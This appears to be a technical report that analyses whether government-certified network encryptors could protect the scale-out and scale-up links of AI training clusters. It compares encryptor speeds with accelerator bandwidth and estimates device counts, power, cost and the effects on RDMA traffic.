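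When the counter runs out, the device needs a new key, because restarting from zero would repeat nonces. A MACsec port without a new key stops carrying traffic. Seaman thought key agreement could keep up with a key change every few seconds, but with little margin. He was more worried about software upgrades, which can suspend key agreement for about a minute. At 400 Gb/s, a 32-bit counter lasts a minute only if the average frame takes up at least about 700 bytes on the line.

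IEEE's *802.1AEbw-2013* (2013) addressed this by adding a 64-bit counter to MACsec for speeds of 100 Gb/s and above. At the same frame rate, the counter would last almost a thousand years. ESP had offered one since 2005. In both protocols, only the lower 32 bits travel with the packet, so the frame format and overhead stay the same. The receiver works out the upper 32 bits from the packets it has already verified. The IEEE editors expected this step to need dedicated circuits at such speeds and chose the test that used fewer logic gates.

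Packet rate was an obstacle, but the standards bodies removed the most serious part of it four years before the NSA certified the KG-142.

### Latency

AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds. A pipeline that completes one round per clock cycle delivers its first block after 14 nanoseconds at 1 GHz, so the cipher adds very little delay. The receiving device spends longer waiting for the end of the packet. The authentication tag arrives last, and Kent requires the device to check it before passing on any decrypted data, so the device must store the entire packet first. The sender can avoid this wait by transmitting the front of a packet while it encrypts the rest.

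The table shows how long each packet takes to arrive, in microseconds. This is the minimum delay at the receiving encryptor.

| Line speed | 1,500 bytes | 4,096 bytes | 9,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 1.2 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 400 Gb/s | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Table lookups, internal transfers and queues add to these times. Queues form when packets arrive at the red port faster than their longer encrypted versions can leave the black port.

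Makers publish almost no measurements. General Dynamics claims "near zero traffic latency" for the ES100 and "low latency" for the TACLANE-10G, but gives no number for either. *Securing U.S. Government Data-In-Motion*, a brochure for the French company Thales' high-speed encryptors, claims less than 4 microseconds at 10 Gb/s. Those devices have commercial, Common Criteria and NATO approvals but no listed Type 1 certification. Thales does not state the packet size or say whether the figure covers one device or a pair. The figure cannot include the wait for a full 9,000-byte packet, which takes 7.2 microseconds to arrive at that speed. Thales describes its design as "cut-through", meaning that a device starts sending a packet before it has received all of it. A receiving device cannot do this if it holds the data back until it has checked the tag, so the claim may not apply to authenticated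 traffic in large packets.

Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond, so encryptors that take four microseconds at each end add as much delay as 1.6 kilometres of cable. That is insignificant between Virginia and Colorado, where the trip takes more than 10 milliseconds. Inside a data hall, the cables are so short that the encryptors cause most of the delay, and collective operations repeat that delay many times.

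### Other explanations for the speed ceiling

Public sources describe several features of certified equipment that could slow it down or make it expensive. None of these sources includes measurements of the lost speed, so the link between these features and the speed ceiling is an inference.

The separation of red and black is a documented part of the design. General Dynamics' newer chassis also has separate ports for management and key loading, which can operate at a different classification level from the traffic. Separate circuits for each side probably mean more chips, and all the traffic has to cross between them through the cryptographic module. However, General Dynamics has designed a 400 Gb/s module and Viasat is developing a device for 1.6 Tb/s each way, so both companies evidently believe that separation is compatible with much more than 100 Gb/s.

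The same argument applies to protection against tampering and faults. *Ethernet Data Encryption device (EDE) interoperability* (Seaman, 2015) recommends that extracting the keys should cost more than it is worth, even for a thief who has the encryptor. MACsec's rule that a port stops when it runs out of packet numbers is a simple example of failing safely. Type 1 devices may go further and run two copies of the cipher to compare their outputs, but no public source confirms this. Running two copies would double the number of pipelines without slowing them.

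Electronic equipment also gives off radio and electrical signals that can reveal the data inside it. The government's standards for limiting these signals are called TEMPEST, and the TACLANE-10G's datasheet lists Level 1, the strictest. The shielding and filtering used to meet them add weight and make cooling harder, and faster circuits produce more heat. Public sources do not link TEMPEST to any limit on throughput.

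Programmable chips, called *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), are a more likely cause of delay. Software can rewire them after manufacture, which suits equipment whose algorithms the government may want to change, but they run at lower clock speeds than custom chips. At 400 MHz, a realistic speed for an FPGA, 800 Gb/s would take sixteen AES pipelines in each direction instead of seven. Intel (2024) documents a ready-made MACsec block for its FPGAs, including the 64-bit counter, so the technique works on programmable hardware. Owners can upgrade the KG-142's software, which is consistent with an FPGA inside, but neither Viasat nor General Dynamics appears to have said what chips its encryptors use.

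A small market would explain why a company might choose programmable chips. Viasat's 100,000 devices of all kinds average fewer than 4,000 a year. If a custom chip cost $50 million to design, a round number for illustration, a company selling 1,000 top-speed encryptors would have to add $50,000 to the price of each to recover that cost. A maker of commercial network equipment that sells a million chips would add $50.

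Evaluation takes time. The ES400 still had no announced certificate nearly four years after its contract, but nobody has published how that period was divided between design and testing. Kent points out that if a device derives its nonces from the packet counter, the circuits that generate the counter become critical to security, so a laboratory has to examine them too. He was writing about FIPS 140-2, the government's standard for commercial cryptographic modules, but the reasoning also applies to MACsec, which builds its nonces this way. An ESP device can avoid the problem by generating the nonce separately and sending it, which adds 8 bytes to each packet.

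Evaluation delays a fast device without reducing its speed. This delay and the small market explain the record better than any physical limit does. Commercial chips already encrypt with AES-GCM at higher speeds, and the makers of Type 1 equipment have faster designs. Those designs are not certified, and there are too few customers to pay for certifying them sooner.

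## How much traffic does a training cluster's network carry?

Each GPU in Nvidia's newest rack can send 1.6 Tb/s into the scale-out network, sixteen times what a KG-142 can encrypt. It can send another 12 Tb/s over the scale-up network to the other GPUs in the rack. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 800 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth each can send 80 Pb/s (80 million Gb/s). Training leaves the links idle part of the time but fills them in bursts, and accelerators often have to wait for a burst to finish.

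### Rates for each accelerator

The table gives maximum rates in Gb/s in each direction. The last column shows how many accelerators a single scale-up network can join.

| Accelerator | Scale-out | Scale-up | Accelerators per scale-up network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300 NVL72 rack) | 800 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72 rack) | 1,600 | 12,000 | 72 |
| Google Ironwood | 100 | 4,800 | 9,216 |
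| Google TPU 8t | 400 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 200 | 8,800 or 17,600 | 144 |

Nvidia advertises 800 Gb/s of network connectivity per GPU for Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia's design guide *System Hardware & Components* recommends at least 400 gigabytes per second (3,200 Gb/s) "per GPU", four times as much. That figure makes sense only as the total for a tray of four GPUs.

Nvidia's product page lists 0.45 TB/s of networking per Rubin GPU, counting both directions, which is 1.8 Tb/s each way. In January 2026, Nvidia had described a 1.6 Tb/s connection for each GPU, plus an 800 Gb/s networking processor, the BlueField-4, on each tray of four GPUs. That processor adds 200 Gb/s per GPU, which is exactly the difference between the two figures. The Chinese technology site IT之家 found, in *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升*, that Nvidia had raised its figure for a pair of GPUs from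 0.8 to 0.9 TB/s between June and October 2026. Nvidia has given no reason for the increase. If it started counting the BlueField, the connection between GPUs is no faster, so the table uses 1.6 Tb/s.

At about the same time, in September 2026, Nvidia cut Rubin's listed scale-up (NVLink) bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU, or from 14.4 to 12 Tb/s each way, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes the cut to poor signal integrity, meaning the electrical signals reportedly could not stay clean enough at the planned frequency.

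Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 1,200 GB/s of scale-up bandwidth for each Ironwood tensor processing unit (TPU), counting both directions, and 100 Gb/s on the data centre network. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that its successor for training, the TPU 8t, has twice the scale-up bandwidth and up to four times the scale-out bandwidth. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* likewise lists 19.2 Tb/s of scale-up and 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth per chip. The 19.2 Tb/s must count both directions, because it is twice Ironwood's two-way total of 1,200 GB/s, or 9.6 Tb/s.

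AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists 28,800 Gb/s of scale-out networking for a group of 144 Trainium3 chips, or 200 Gb/s per chip. It also lists 2,048 GiB/s of scale-up bandwidth per chip but doesn't specify whether that covers one direction or both, so the table gives two values.

Nvidia's scale-out rate is sixteen times Ironwood's, largely because Google connects far more chips without using the scale-out network. A Rubin GPU can reach only the 71 others in its rack without that network, while an Ironwood chip can reach 9,215 others. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025), a set of Google conference slides, shows network cards carrying only storage traffic and traffic for computation that spans several of these 9,216-chip groups, which Google calls superpods.

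A scale-up network of that size extends well beyond one rack. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a TPU 8t superpod fills 300 racks. Encrypting only the scale-out network would leave the scale-up links between those racks unencrypted.

### Injection and bisection bandwidth

*Injection bandwidth* is the rate at which all the accelerators together can send data into the network:

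injection bandwidth = number of accelerators × rate per accelerator.

For 100,000 accelerators at 800 Gb/s, that is 80 Pb/s in each direction.

*Bisection bandwidth* measures how much the network can carry from one side of the cluster to the other. Divide the accelerators into two equal halves and add up the capacity of the links between them, choosing the division that gives the smallest total. In a *non-blocking* network, every accelerator in one half can send at full speed to a partner in the other half at the same time, so

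bisection bandwidth = (number of accelerators ÷ 2) × rate per accelerator.

The example cluster would have 40 Pb/s each way. The aggregate figure would be 80.

The amount of traffic crossing the bisection varies greatly between collective operations. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends only to its neighbour, so a well-ordered ring crosses the middle of the cluster once in each direction. In an *all-to-all* operation, every accelerator sends different data to every other, so about half of each accelerator's traffic crosses the bisection. At full speed, the example cluster would need 20 Pb/s each way.

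Google has published the size and bandwidth of one network of this scale. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, describe a network that joins up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips with up to 47 Pb/s of non-blocking bisection bandwidth. At 400 Gb/s per chip, the injection bandwidth is

134,000 × 400 Gb/s = 53.6 Pb/s

in each direction, and the formula gives a bisection of 26.8 Pb/s each way. Google's 47 Pb/s therefore has to be the sum of both directions. If it were the figure for one direction, each chip would need a 700 Gb/s connection. Halved, it comes to 23.5 Pb/s, or about 350 Gb/s per chip, an eighth less than the nominal rate. Google does not explain the difference.

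The design allows a maximum of 134,000 chips. Google had not yet released the chip to customers when it published the figures, and in mid-November 2026 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still marked the TPU 8t as "coming soon". Ironwood is already on general sale. A full Ironwood superpod of 9,216 chips can inject 0.92 Pb/s into the data centre network and 44 Pb/s into its own scale-up network.

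Amazon's network has a capacity of the same order of magnitude as Google's. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* advertises hundreds of thousands of Trainium3 chips in one non-blocking network, and every 100,000 chips can inject 20 Pb/s. Rubin clusters reach similar totals with far fewer chips. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. If each GPU gets the standard 1.6 Tb/s, the site could inject 44 Pb/s, about four-fifths of Virgo's total with a fifth as many accelerators.

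### The switches

Hashrate Index, a hardware publication, lists Nvidia's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch chip at 102.4 Tb/s. Switch makers conventionally count each port once, so the chip can receive 102.4 Tb/s while sending the same amount. The listed figure is 1,024 times the rate of a KG-142.

A network designer can divide a switch chip's capacity into 128 ports of 800 Gb/s or 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. In a non-blocking network with two layers of switches, each first-layer chip uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the second layer, so 800 Gb/s ports allow at most 128 × 64 = 8,192 accelerators. With 200 Gb/s ports, two layers can connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 accelerators, each of which splits its 800 Gb/s across four parallel networks, or *planes*. A 100,000-accelerator cluster built this way needs about 2,350 switch chips. Virgo also has two layers and several planes, which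 Siman-Tov and Singh credit with lowering latency.

Scale-up networks may have no switches between neighbouring chips. Ironwood chips form a *3D torus*, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces connect, and each chip has links to its six nearest neighbours. This suits traffic passed around rings of neighbours but leaves little bandwidth between the two halves of the network. In a block of 8 × 16 × 16 chips, the narrowest cut between halves crosses 256 links of 800 Gb/s each way, for a bisection bandwidth of 205 Tb/s. A non-blocking network for the same 2,048 chips would have 4.9 Pb/s. In an all-to-all exchange across the whole torus block, each chip could use only about 400 Gb/s of its 4,800 Gb/s.

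The mismatch has become more important with *mixture-of-experts* models, which route each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks and so rely on all-to-all exchanges. AWS replaced a two-dimensional torus with a switched network for Trainium3 partly for this reason. Google did something similar for the TPU 8i, its chip for running models, but kept the torus for the TPU 8t. Gupta and Mugazambi defend that choice by arguing that dense training mostly involves communication between neighbours.

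### How much of the capacity training uses

Operators publish capacity more readily than traffic measurements, but Siman-Tov and Singh give some evidence from Google's network, including a trace of an AI training job that sends at full line rate in bursts shorter than a millisecond. The bursts are synchronised because the accelerators all reach the same point in the calculation at about the same time. Siman-Tov and Singh also report that a single slow machine can hold back an entire cluster. Google has a commercial interest in describing older networks as inadequate, but the bursts follow from how collective operations work.

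An accelerator that sends at 800 Gb/s for one millisecond produces 100 megabytes. An encryptor that runs at 100 Gb/s can forward only 12.5 megabytes in that time, so it has to store the other 87.5, and the last of the data leaves 7 milliseconds late. If its memory is too small, it has to drop packets or signal the sender to slow down.

The effect on a whole training step depends on how much data the accelerators exchange and whether they can compute during the exchange. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose each accelerator computes for 2 seconds per step and holds 20 gigabytes of gradients, which it must combine with those of its counterparts in other racks. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends nearly twice the size of its gradients, about 40 gigabytes or 320 gigabits. The table shows how long the step takes if the exchange begins only after the computation ends, and if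 the two overlap completely.

| Scale-out rate each way | Time to send 320 gigabits | Step without overlap | Step with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 Gb/s | 0.2 s | 2.2 s | 2 s |
| 800 Gb/s | 0.4 s | 2.4 s | 2 s |
| 400 Gb/s | 0.8 s | 2.8 s | 2 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 3.2 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 32 s | 34 s | 32 s |

At 800 Gb/s without overlap, the link is busy for only a sixth of the step, and its average load is 133 Gb/s. A 200 Gb/s device could carry that average load, but it would take 1.6 seconds to send the gradients and lengthen the step by half. A 100 Gb/s device could not carry even the average, and it would make the step more than twice as long without overlap and 60% longer with it.

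Real training falls between the last two columns. Software calculates gradients from the model's last layer to its first, so it can start sending the last layer's gradients while it works on the others. The first layer's gradients are ready only at the end, and the accelerators can't finish the step without them. All-to-all exchanges in mixture-of-experts models are harder to overlap with computation, because the next part of the calculation usually needs their results. Developers can keep most of these exchanges on the scale-up network if the experts fit within one rack or pod.

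A single 100 Gb/s device in the ring would cause the same slowdown. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* sets the TPU 8t a target of more than 97% "goodput", the share of time a system spends on productive computing. He counts hardware failures, network stalls and restarts as losses, and says each percentage point can mean days of training time. Even the 400 Gb/s row, which corresponds to the fastest TACLANE module General Dynamics advertises, adds 17% to the step time without overlap, several times the loss Google's target allows for all those causes together.

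### Accelerators and encryptors since 2016

The next table compares Nvidia's data centre GPUs with the fastest certified encryptor available new in the same year. All rates are in Gb/s each way. The scale-up rates are half the two-way totals in Hardwareluxx's history of NVLink. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives both the scale-up and scale-out rates for the H100. The earlier scale-out rates and the one for 2024 come from the ports on Nvidia's eight-GPU servers. The DGX-1, which Nvidia sold first with the P100 and then with the V100, shared four 100 Gb/s ports among its eight GPUs. The A100 server had a 200 Gb/s port for each GPU, and the B200 server had a 400 Gb/s port for each.

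| Year | GPU | Scale-out | Scale-up | Encryptor | Scale-out ÷ encryptor | Scale-up ÷ encryptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 50 | 640 | 10 | 5 | 64 |
| 2017 | V100 | 50 | 1,200 | 100 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 2020 | A100 | 200 | 2,400 | 100 | 2 | 24 |
| 2022 | H100 | 400 | 3,600 | 100 | 4 | 36 |
| 2024 | Blackwell (B200) | 400 | 7,200 | 100 | 4 | 72 |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | 800 | 7,200 | 100 | 8 | 72 |
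| 2026 | Rubin | 1,600 | 12,000 | 100 | 16 | 120 |

The gap narrowed sharply once, in 2017, when the NSA certified the KG-142. For a time, one certified encryptor could have carried the scale-out traffic of two GPUs. Since then, Nvidia has increased the scale-out rate per GPU 32-fold, an average of 47% a year, while the fastest certified encryptor has stayed at 100 Gb/s.

Google's chips had fallen behind Nvidia's in data centre bandwidth per chip, and they overtook the encryptors later. The TPU v5p had 50 Gb/s, and its successors Trillium and Ironwood had 100 Gb/s, the same as a KG-142. The TPU 8t has four times the bandwidth of a KG-142, and Amazon's Trainium3 has twice. Each of the three companies' newest chips therefore has more bandwidth than the fastest certified encryptor, but only Nvidia's exceeds it by more than a factor of ten.

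New encryptors could narrow the gap. If the NSA certified General Dynamics' 400 Gb/s module, Rubin's scale-out rate would be four times the encryptor's, the same ratio as for the H100 in 2022. Viasat's planned successor to the KG-142, at 1.6 Tb/s each way, would match the scale-out rate of one Rubin GPU. However, Nvidia's scale-out rate has doubled every two years on average since 2022. If that continues, its GPUs will reach 3.2 Tb/s in 2028, twice the planned Viasat device's rate.

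## What would it take to put a certified encryptor on every link?

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with 800 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth, would need 200,000 of the fastest encryptors that General Dynamics advertises just to encrypt the links between the accelerators and their first switches. Those encryptors would draw 128 MW. The same job would take 1.6 million of the fastest encryptors that the NSA is known to have certified, at a total list price of $267 billion. An owner could halve these numbers by encrypting from accelerator to accelerator, but then each encryptor could not connect to enough others, and the switches could no longer manage the traffic properly.

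### Devices, power and price

Each link needs an encryptor at both ends. In a non-blocking network, every tier of links has as much total capacity as the first, so

devices = 2 × accelerators × tiers × (rate per accelerator ÷ rate per device).

A TACLANE-ASP with two ES400 modules encrypts 800 Gb/s, so the last term is 1. The term is 8 for the KG-142 and 80 for the TACLANE-10G. With 800 Gb/s switch ports, a cluster of this size needs three tiers of switches and therefore three tiers of links.

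| Device | Links encrypted | Devices | Power | Rack units | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-ASP, two ES400 | First tier | 200,000 | 128 MW | 200,000 | Not public |
| TACLANE-ASP, two ES400 | All three tiers | 600,000 | 384 MW | 600,000 | Not public |
| KG-142 | First tier | 1.6 million | 226 MW | 1.6 million | $267 billion |
| KG-142 | All three tiers | 4.8 million | 677 MW | 4.8 million | $800 billion |
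| TACLANE-10G | First tier | 16 million | 3,360 MW | 32 million | $1.07 trillion |
| TACLANE-10G | All three tiers | 48 million | 10,080 MW | 96 million | $3.2 trillion |

The first two rows assume that the NSA certifies the ES400. Splitting each accelerator's bandwidth across four 200 Gb/s planes would allow a two-tier network, which would need 400,000 ASPs and 256 MW. That assumes each ES400 module can serve two 200 Gb/s links. General Dynamics says owners can break out a module's capacity into different configurations but doesn't list them.

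The cluster itself would draw roughly 2 kW per accelerator, or 200 MW in total, including processors, memory and switches but not cooling. Encrypting the first tier with ASPs would add 64% to that, and encrypting all three tiers with them would nearly triple it. KG-142s on the first tier alone would use more power than the cluster. Each accelerator's link would need 80 TACLANE-10Gs at each end, filling 160 rack units and drawing 16.8 kW at that end. The two ends together would draw 33.6 kW, about seventeen times the accelerator's 2 kW. The newer TACLANE-ES10 would cut the power needed to encrypt the first tier from 3,360 MW to 352 MW, but it would still take 16 million devices.

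The ASPs would also take up more rack space than the GPUs. Nvidia fits 72 GPUs in a rack, so 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks. The 200,000 ASPs would fill nearly 4,800 racks of 42 units, not counting cables.

General Dynamics gives prices for the ASP only on request. Viasat (2025) lists the 100 Gb/s KG-142 at $166,750 with a five-year warranty. Sixteen of them, enough to protect the first link of a single accelerator, would cost $2.7 million, while the accelerator itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. The TACLANE-10G price comes from one order for a single device, which an Air Force squadron in Alaska placed for $66,875, according to HigherGov's *Taclane 10G Cyber Capable Encryptor* (2022), a copy of the government's award notice.

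A buyer of a million devices would not pay list price, and Viasat offers volume discounts. Its price list also suggests that much of the price is a charge for speed. The 10 Gb/s KG-142 costs $82,230, and its owner can later raise it to 100 Gb/s with a $101,200 software licence and faster optical modules. So the hardware presumably costs Viasat less than $82,230. Even at $82,230 each, the first tier would cost $132 billion.

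Production would be another obstacle. Viasat took more than 25 years to deliver 100,000 high-assurance devices of all kinds, and covering the first tier with KG-142s would take sixteen times that number. Each one is a controlled cryptographic item that the owner must track individually.

With so many devices, failures would also be frequent. General Dynamics puts the ASP's mean time between failures at more than 250,000 hours, or 28 years. At that rate, 200,000 of them would have a failure about every 75 minutes, and 600,000 about every 25 minutes. The KG-142's predicted figure is 150,000 hours, so 1.6 million of them would average one failure every six minutes. Viasat's 2017 datasheet lists 15 minutes to swap a unit. Each failure would cut or slow an accelerator's connection, which can hold up every other accelerator in the same collective operation. Viasat handles failures with a spare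 unit for each group, and one spare for every eight KG-142s would raise the first-tier total to 1.8 million.

### Encrypting each hop

The table assumes hop-by-hop encryption, in which each device is paired only with the one at the other end of its cable. Every switch receives decrypted packets and can handle them normally. The disadvantage is that the switches are red equipment. A three-tier network for this cluster needs about 3,900 switch chips of 102.4 Tb/s, and an attacker who controlled any one of them could read whatever passed through it.

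Some of the cables would also be red, because the encryptors would need racks of their own. The 72 ASPs for one rack of GPUs would draw 46 kW and take up 72 rack units, which is more than a single empty rack holds. A switch with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s would need 128 ASPs, which fill three racks. Unencrypted cables would therefore run from each GPU rack to its encryptors, and from the encryptors at the far end to the switch. Accelerators are usually close to their first switch, so these exposed cables could be as long as the encrypted cable between them. If the owner considers the exposed cables safe, they have little reason to encrypt the rest of the link.

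Each hop also adds delay. A packet that crosses the top tier of a three-tier network travels over six links and passes through twelve encryptors. At 400 Gb/s, waiting for the whole of a 4,096-byte packet at each receiving device adds at least half a microsecond over the six links. If the full delay is 1 microsecond per device, the packet arrives 12 microseconds late. In a ring all-reduce among 1,000 accelerators, which takes 1,998 rounds, the delay would reach 24 milliseconds if every transfer crossed the top tier. A sensible ring keeps most transfers in the lower tiers, and tree-shaped methods use far fewer rounds. The added delay is tolerable for an exchange that takes 400 milliseconds to send, but it matters much more for short messages, such as those in the many small all-to-all exchanges of a mixture-of-experts model.

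### Encrypting from end to end

An owner could instead put one encryptor beside each accelerator and leave traffic encrypted until it reaches the destination accelerator, so the switches and everything else in between would handle only encrypted traffic. The number of encryptors would then not depend on the number of tiers. The cluster would need 100,000 ASPs drawing 64 MW, or 800,000 KG-142s drawing 113 MW and costing $133 billion. Either count is a sixth of what encrypting every hop of a three-tier network would require.

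The new limit is how many partners each encryptor can have. General Dynamics lists 32 simultaneous connectivity associations for each ES100 module and gives no number for the ES400. Viasat (2018) announced up to 32 simultaneous peer-to-peer connections for the KG-142. Both companies describe their devices as supporting single or multiple point-to-point connections, so each association presumably joins two encryptors.

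Whether 32 is enough depends on the collective operation. The table counts the partners that each accelerator needs outside its own rack of 72.

| Exchange | Partners outside the rack |
|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | At most 2 |
| Recursive doubling among all 100,000 accelerators | About 17 |
| All-to-all among 288 accelerators in four racks | 216 |
| All-to-all among same-position accelerators in every rack | About 1,390 |

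In *recursive doubling*, an accelerator exchanges data with a new partner in each round, doubling the number of accelerators whose data it has combined. Some of these partners may be in the same rack, so 17 is a maximum. Developers can also reduce the number of partners by sending data over the scale-up network first. In the last row, each accelerator sends data only to accelerators in the same position in other racks, which pass it on to the correct accelerator within their rack. With 32 partners, this method can connect 33 racks, or 2,376 accelerators.

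A ring or recursive-doubling exchange would therefore fit within the limit, but an all-to-all exchange across the whole cluster would exceed it. In practice, training uses several patterns at once. An accelerator might belong to one ring that combines gradients and another group that exchanges expert data, and it also needs connections for storage. When a spare replaces a failed machine, every encryptor that communicated with the old machine has to agree on keys with the new one.

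A single key for the whole cluster would avoid the need for separate associations, but anyone who stole the key from one device could read all the traffic, and each receiver would still have to track a packet counter for every sender. Separate keys for every pair of accelerators would require five billion associations.

IP encryptors can hold more security associations. The TACLANE-10G can hold 4,096 pairs, and General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Product Update Description* (2022) describes added support for up to 4,095 associations that an operator sets up manually. That is enough for the 1,390 partners in the last row, but the TACLANE-10G has a tenth of the KG-142's speed.

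Ethernet encryptors are also difficult to use end to end, because large Ethernet clusters usually forward packets between switches by IP address, and MACsec encrypts the IP header. Either the first switch would have to wrap each encrypted frame in a new IP packet, or the owner would have to run the whole network as a single Ethernet domain, which is hard to manage at this size.

### What the switches can no longer do

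End-to-end encryption hides information that switches use to keep RDMA fast. The first problem is load balancing. A switch with several equally short routes usually picks one by *hashing* the addresses and port numbers in the packet header. Packets of the same flow take the same route and arrive in order, while different flows spread out. With an encryptor in place, the switch can read only the outer addresses, so it treats all the flows between two accelerators as one. The KG-142 has a mode that encrypts even the original Ethernet addresses, to hide who is communicating.

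Suppose a switch has 64 uplinks and receives 64 of these merged flows, each large enough to fill an uplink. If it assigns them at random, the share of uplinks with no traffic is

(1 − 1/64)^64 ≈ 37%.

About 23 uplinks would be idle, while others would each carry two or three competing flows. The whole collective operation would run only as fast as the accelerators that share an uplink. Unencrypted RDMA traffic has the same problem because it consists of a few large flows, but software can split those flows. Training traffic is also predictable, so an operator could plan the routes in advance, but the plan would have to change after every failure.

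Some newer networks abandon hashing and send the packets of a single flow over all the available routes. This balances the load well but delivers packets out of order. *LCMP* (2026), a paper on routing RDMA traffic between data centres, notes that RDMA performs worse when packets are reordered. Newer network cards handle reordering better, but an encryptor's anti-replay check may discard late packets before they reach the card. On a busy 400 Gb/s link, ESP's default window spans about 5 microseconds, so a packet falls far outside it if its route takes 50 microseconds longer than the fastest. MACsec's default window is zero, so it rejects every late packet. Many RDMA cards respond to a loss by resending everything from the missing packet onward, so a few rejected packets can waste a large share of the link's bandwidth.

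An owner can widen the replay window, but in MACsec this weakens the protection. The standard checks only that a frame's number is not too old, so an attacker could replay a recorded frame whose number was still inside the window. Hop-by-hop encryption avoids the problem because frames on a single cable arrive in the order they were sent.

*Congestion marks* are two bits in the IP header that a switch sets when its queue is getting long. The receiver then tells the sender to slow down. If an Ethernet encryptor has encrypted the IP header, the switch cannot set the mark, and any change to the encrypted data would make the authentication tag fail. An IP encryptor adds an outer header that the switch can mark, and internet standards allow the receiving encryptor to copy the mark into the original packet. But copying the mark lets the black side send a signal into the red network, which a government's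 security policy may forbid.

Pause frames are a problem even with hop-by-hop encryption. RDMA over Ethernet often relies on Priority Flow Control, in which a receiver whose buffers are nearly full sends a pause frame telling the device at the other end of the link to stop sending. IEEE's rules confine these frames to a single link, so an ordinary bridge does not forward them, and an Ethernet encryptor is a type of bridge. Viasat's KG-142 datasheet lists "configurable address filtering", which may let the encryptor forward pause frames, but the datasheet does not mention them. An encryptor that does not forward pause frames would have to generate its own and have enough memory to hold the waiting data.

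If the encryptor does forward them, the delay increases the memory that each switch must set aside. Data continue to arrive while the pause frame is travelling, and the receiver needs *headroom* to store them:

headroom = link speed × round-trip time.

An 800 Gb/s link delivers 100 kilobytes per microsecond. If an encryptor at each end delays every packet by 1 microsecond, the round trip grows by 4 microseconds and each port needs another 400 kilobytes of headroom. A switch with 128 ports would have to reserve another 51 megabytes for each class of traffic that must not lose packets. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) assumes an average delay of only 600 nanoseconds and already considers headroom a significant challenge for the next generation of switches, because a switch cannot use this memory for anything else without risking packet loss.

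Some networks, including Nvidia's InfiniBand, can also add up gradients inside their switches, so each accelerator sends its gradient once and receives the sum. In a ring all-reduce, it sends almost twice as much. With 20 gigabytes of gradients and an 800 Gb/s connection, sending takes about 0.2 seconds with addition in the switches and 0.4 seconds with a ring. If computation takes 2 seconds and doesn't overlap with communication, a training step takes 2.2 seconds instead of 2.4. End-to-end encryption would lose this saving because a switch cannot add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM. Hop-by-hop encryption keeps it because the switch handles the gradients unencrypted, but an attacker who controls the switch can then read them.

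### Measurements of encrypted RDMA

Neither General Dynamics nor Viasat appears to have published a test of RDMA traffic through its encryptors. The available measurements come from network cards that encrypt the traffic themselves. *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022), a US Air Force master's thesis, tested Nvidia's BlueField-2, a 100 Gb/s network card. The card's encryption circuits carried nearly 86 Gb/s of IPsec-protected traffic over RoCEv2, the version of RDMA that runs in IP packets over Ethernet. Packet headers account for part of the gap between that and 100 Gb/s, so encryption reduced throughput by less than 14%.

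Software cannot encrypt these links. NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload* says that RoCE packets bypass the operating system's network software, so IPsec can protect them only if the card does all the work. It also warns that the BlueField-2 and one older card may limit bandwidth in applications that use 100 Gb/s or more with a substantial share of IPsec traffic. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which describes an open RDMA design for network cards, compared AES in the card with AES on the host's processors. The card's AES circuit took ten clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds. The processors encrypted only about 29 Gb/s (3,600 megabytes per second) on gigabyte-sized transfers, partly because of the way the test triggered the encryption.

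These results show that RDMA can work with encryption at 100 Gb/s when the encryption hardware sits on the data path. They provide little evidence of how an external encryptor would perform at 800 Gb/s. The 25 nanoseconds cover only the AES step, and two directly connected cards don't have the problems with routes, packet markings and communication partners that a cluster of 100,000 cards would have.

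### Scale-up links

Certified encryptors could not protect a scale-up network such as NVLink, even if they were faster, because they cannot process its link format. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the links also run through short copper cables at the back of the rack, with no ordinary network port where an owner could insert another device.

Even if an ASP could encrypt NVLink, each Blackwell GPU would need nine at each end of its links to carry the 7.2 Tb/s it sends each way. Those 18 devices would draw 11.5 kW. A rack of 72 GPUs would need 1,296 of them, drawing 830 kW, about six times the power of the rack itself. In September 2026, Nvidia cut Rubin's listed rate from 14.4 Tb/s to 12 Tb/s. Each Rubin GPU would need 30 devices drawing 19.2 kW at the new rate, or 36 drawing 23 kW at the old one. GPUs also use scale-up links to read one another's memory directly, so an extra microsecond at each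 end would hurt more than it does on the scale-out network.

An owner of Nvidia racks can lock the cabinet, which contains the whole scale-up network. Google's TPU 8t superpods need a larger guarded area because their scale-up links connect 300 racks.

### Encrypting only some of the links

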